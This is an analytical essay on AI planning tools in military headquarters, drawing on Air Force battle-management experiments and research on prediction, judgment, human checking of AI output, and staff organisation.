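Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) explains that the conditions favoured the software. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Many knew air operations but not the other kinds of warfare involved, and one participant had only two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people forgot under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted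 all the data by hand so its software could use it. People also had to add weather effects manually because the simulation could not fully represent them.

None of the tools was ready for a working headquarters. Drafting a course of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If all 13 steps took equally long, doing this one instantly would save less than 8 percent of the total time.

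Even so, the result is hard to dismiss. More than half of the human plans failed, so a staff without AI would also have had a lot to check.

*USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that the Air Force again observed faster decisions in a larger experiment in 2026. Researchers also collected workload data in a later DASH experiment. One of its leaders said that good teamwork between people and machines can free an operator's attention, according to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Workload figures would be better evidence of the C2 burden than planning speed is, but the official accounts of DASH-2 and DASH-3 don't include any or address whether a headquarters could manage with fewer people.

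### The case for relief

AI saves the most time when a plan is slow to write and quick to check. In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, Hinote (2024), a retired US Air Force general, gives the example of matching aircraft to refuelling tankers, where an experienced planner can quickly see whether the software has done it well. Hinote contrasts this with managing the radio spectrum, where people may be unable to follow the software's reasoning in time.

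The time saved also depends on how many plans an officer has to check. If each check takes three minutes, then with DASH-3's times a human plan takes 22 minutes in total and a machine plan takes four. Generating and checking ten machine plans takes 31 minutes. The battalion could ask for two or three plans that differ in some important way, such as where to cross the river, and still keep most of the time saved.

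Supporters also expect smaller headquarters. War on the Rocks' *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* (2025) predicts that smaller staffs will handle more information than before. Two of its three authors are executives at Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon, and they acknowledge their commercial interest. If the prediction is right, it matters a great deal, because a small headquarters is easier to hide and move.

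Hinote also proposes a way for dispersed headquarters to keep working when their links fail. A commander and staff would train planning algorithms in thousands of simulations and give copies to subordinate headquarters before the fighting starts. The copies would convey what the commander wants in more detail than a written order can. But Hinote expects surprises the first time such software runs in combat. An enemy might deceive it, or it might use up scarce weapons too quickly. Someone in the subordinate headquarters would have to notice such problems and correct the software while it kept running. That person would need to know the commander's intent very well, so smaller staffs may need more experienced officers.

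### Why the work may move instead

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as how long a ford crossing will take. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much. When AI makes prediction easier, staffs make more predictions, so they need more data and more judgment.

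Suppose one plan secures the far bank at 4:00 with a 2 percent chance of harming the village, and another at 5:00 with a 0.5 percent chance. The software ranks the first plan higher if it counts each percentage point of risk as less important than 40 minutes of delay, and the second if it counts it as more important. The commander cannot derive that figure from better predictions of the times and risks. If nobody sets it, the software must still use some rule to rank the plans, and the officers may not know what it is.

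Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the usefulness of AI to vary with the data and the difficulty of the judgment:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well, as in supply and administration | Automation is risky, as when software picks the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together, as in planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

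In DASH-3, software beat people at planning, which seems to contradict *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022). But the organisers supplied the data and the commander's intent, and one company prepared the data carefully, so the test falls close to the top left of the table, where data are good and judgment is clear. The battalion will have old sightings, broken links and an enemy who wants to mislead it. *Prediction and Judgment* stresses that war may lack both good data and clear judgment.

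Their historical argument is less conclusive. Headquarters grew when sensors and digital networks brought in more information, and Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to add to the need for coordination. But people had to read what those earlier tools produced, whereas current AI can read it for them and draft a response. Goldfarb and Lindsay also accept that one human judgment can cover many cases if someone can specify it in advance. Hinote tries to do that with trained algorithms, so much of the dispute is over how many of a battle's choices a commander can make in advance.

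Johnson (2022) goes further in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, arguing that AI cannot reliably help people understand a strategic environment, let alone replace them. Johnson draws on the American strategist John Boyd, who described decisions as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means using experience, culture and new information to make sense of what one sees, and it affects every other step. Johnson expects the line between a machine's prediction and a person's judgment to blur, so that limiting AI to tactical decisions would not contain its strategic effects.

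The claim that AI cannot help now looks too strong. General-purpose models can combine unfamiliar material and explain what it might mean, and the best DASH-3 tool coped with new problems better than people did. The worry that AI blurs the line between summarising and judging is harder to answer. Describing an enemy movement as "a withdrawal" is already an interpretation, and an officer who reads only the summary may not realise that there was anything to judge.

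Since April, US Army Cyber Command has been building teams of AI agents to run, defend and attack computer networks. Its commander said in October that people still check the agents' work every day and retrain them when necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). This checking is an extra job for now, but it may take less time later because the command plans to give the agents more freedom as they prove reliable. Wider use of AI in the Air Force will also require new doctrine, training and permissions, according to Tucker's *Will airmen trust AI?* (2026).

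### When two staffs get different plans

Richard and colleagues describe two staffs who get different plans from the same inputs, which could easily happen between the battalion and its brigade. If the planning software chooses the bridge in 60 percent of runs and the ford in 40 percent, two staffs who each run it once will get different answers 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Three staffs will all get the same answer only 28 percent of the time. The software may also take longer for one staff than for another, because different plans can involve different numbers of steps.

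Each staff could run the problem ten more times to test whether chance caused the difference. If both get the bridge about six times, chance is a good explanation. If one always gets the bridge and the other always gets the ford, the two copies have probably stored or retrieved different information.

Richard and colleagues describe tools that record everything the AI model and its tools produce, as well as every document the software retrieves, so that testers can replay a run. Testers can see from the log which stored items the software used, but not which one changed the plan. To find that out, they have to alter one item at a time and run the software again. A successful replay also shows only that they can reproduce the recorded run, and the live system may still behave differently.

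The two staffs won't have time for all of this at 1:45 in the morning, but they can compare what each plan assumes about the bridge, the timings and the enemy. The commander with authority over both then chooses one plan, and both staffs load that version instead of generating their own again. The disagreement may be useful because it can show that the options are close or that an important fact is missing, which a staff that ran the software only once would not have known.

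### When an officer inherits the software's guesses

A change of shift creates a different problem, as in Richard and colleagues' scenario of the officer who inherits the software's unmarked guesses. At 2:30, part of the battalion's map might be based on these entries:

| Entry | Basis | Time of entry |
|---|---|---|
| Two trucks are at the quarry | Aircraft 3 saw them | 2:26 |
| The trucks will go to the bridge | Inferred from the direction they are facing | 2:27 |
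| The north road is clear | Inferred, because an aircraft saw nothing there at 1:15 | 1:50 |
| Supplies can use the north road | Inferred from the entry above | 2:05 |

Without the middle column, all four entries look equally reliable. The last two might seem to confirm each other, although both depend on a single flight 75 minutes ago.

The software has to record the source and time of each entry as it creates the entry, because an officer may be unable to reconstruct them later. Richard and colleagues found that systems rarely keep such records. With these records, the relieving officer could review the inferences separately. If 60 of the map's 200 entries are inferences and each takes 20 seconds to check, checking them all at handover would take 20 minutes. Checking only the 12 that current orders depend on would take four minutes.

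Correcting a mistake is harder than finding it. If the relieving officer learns that there are mines on the north road, the software must change the supply entry, any summary it has sent to the brigade and the tasks of vehicles already on their way. Richard and colleagues warn that old and corrected information can coexist with nothing to show which is valid. Copies of the old information may also keep causing harm until the correction reaches them. The officer therefore needs a list of everything that used the wrong entry, and should stop the vehicles before correcting the map.

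### Three ways to organise the staff

The battalion has to decide who is responsible for all this checking. It could assign each officer certain functions, assign each officer an area, or put one officer in charge of conflicts between functions. Nobody appears to have compared these arrangements in an experiment, but some of their effects can be inferred from earlier parts of the example.

| Arrangement | What it makes easier | What it makes harder |
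|---|---|---|
| By function | Officers know their machines' limits well | Most conflicts involve two officers |
| By area | One officer sees how all the functions interact in one place | Each officer must understand eight functions, and some conflicts cross boundaries |
| One officer for conflicts | Someone looks at the whole force and can overrule the rest | The other two have less help with their vehicles |

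If the three officers divide the eight functions into groups of three, three and two, only seven of the 28 possible pairs fall within one officer's responsibilities. The other 21 involve two officers, who have to notice a conflict and talk to each other about it. Dividing the force by area instead avoids much of this coordination, but jamming in one area can still cut a radio link in the next.

Johnson recalls the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that complex systems are best run by people close to the problem, while tightly coupled ones need central direction because trouble spreads before local staff can agree on a response. No arrangement is fully satisfactory for a system that is both. The battalion can reduce the difficulty by keeping its areas as separate as possible and centrally directing only the resources they still share, such as radio frequencies and the bridge.

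That favours dividing the force by area and adding one officer for conflicts. Srinivasan and colleagues' AI teams also did better when one member was responsible for the whole result. In the earlier plan, the officer with only one group of vehicles can spend about 22 minutes an hour on conflicts without exceeding the 70 percent limit. But this is also the battalion's only spare capacity if another officer is wounded, and none of it will be left when requests reach 12 a minute, so a fourth officer would be safer.

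The officer responsible for conflicts also needs the authority to settle them. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that air battle managers in the larger Air Force experiment of 2026 had to prepare information for space and cyber operations that they had no authority to carry out. The delay remains if the battalion's officer can see that the jammers are blocking the relay but has to ask someone else to stop them.

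A commander may also be tempted to bypass the staff, especially when AI sends options straight to the commander within seconds. Simonetti and Tripodi worry that leaders who can see the whole battlefield will act less like a coach and more like a chess player who moves every piece. That could end mission command and the advice of a qualified staff. The battalion could send each option to the commander and the conflict officer at the same time, and require both to agree before it changes the tasks of more than one group of vehicles.
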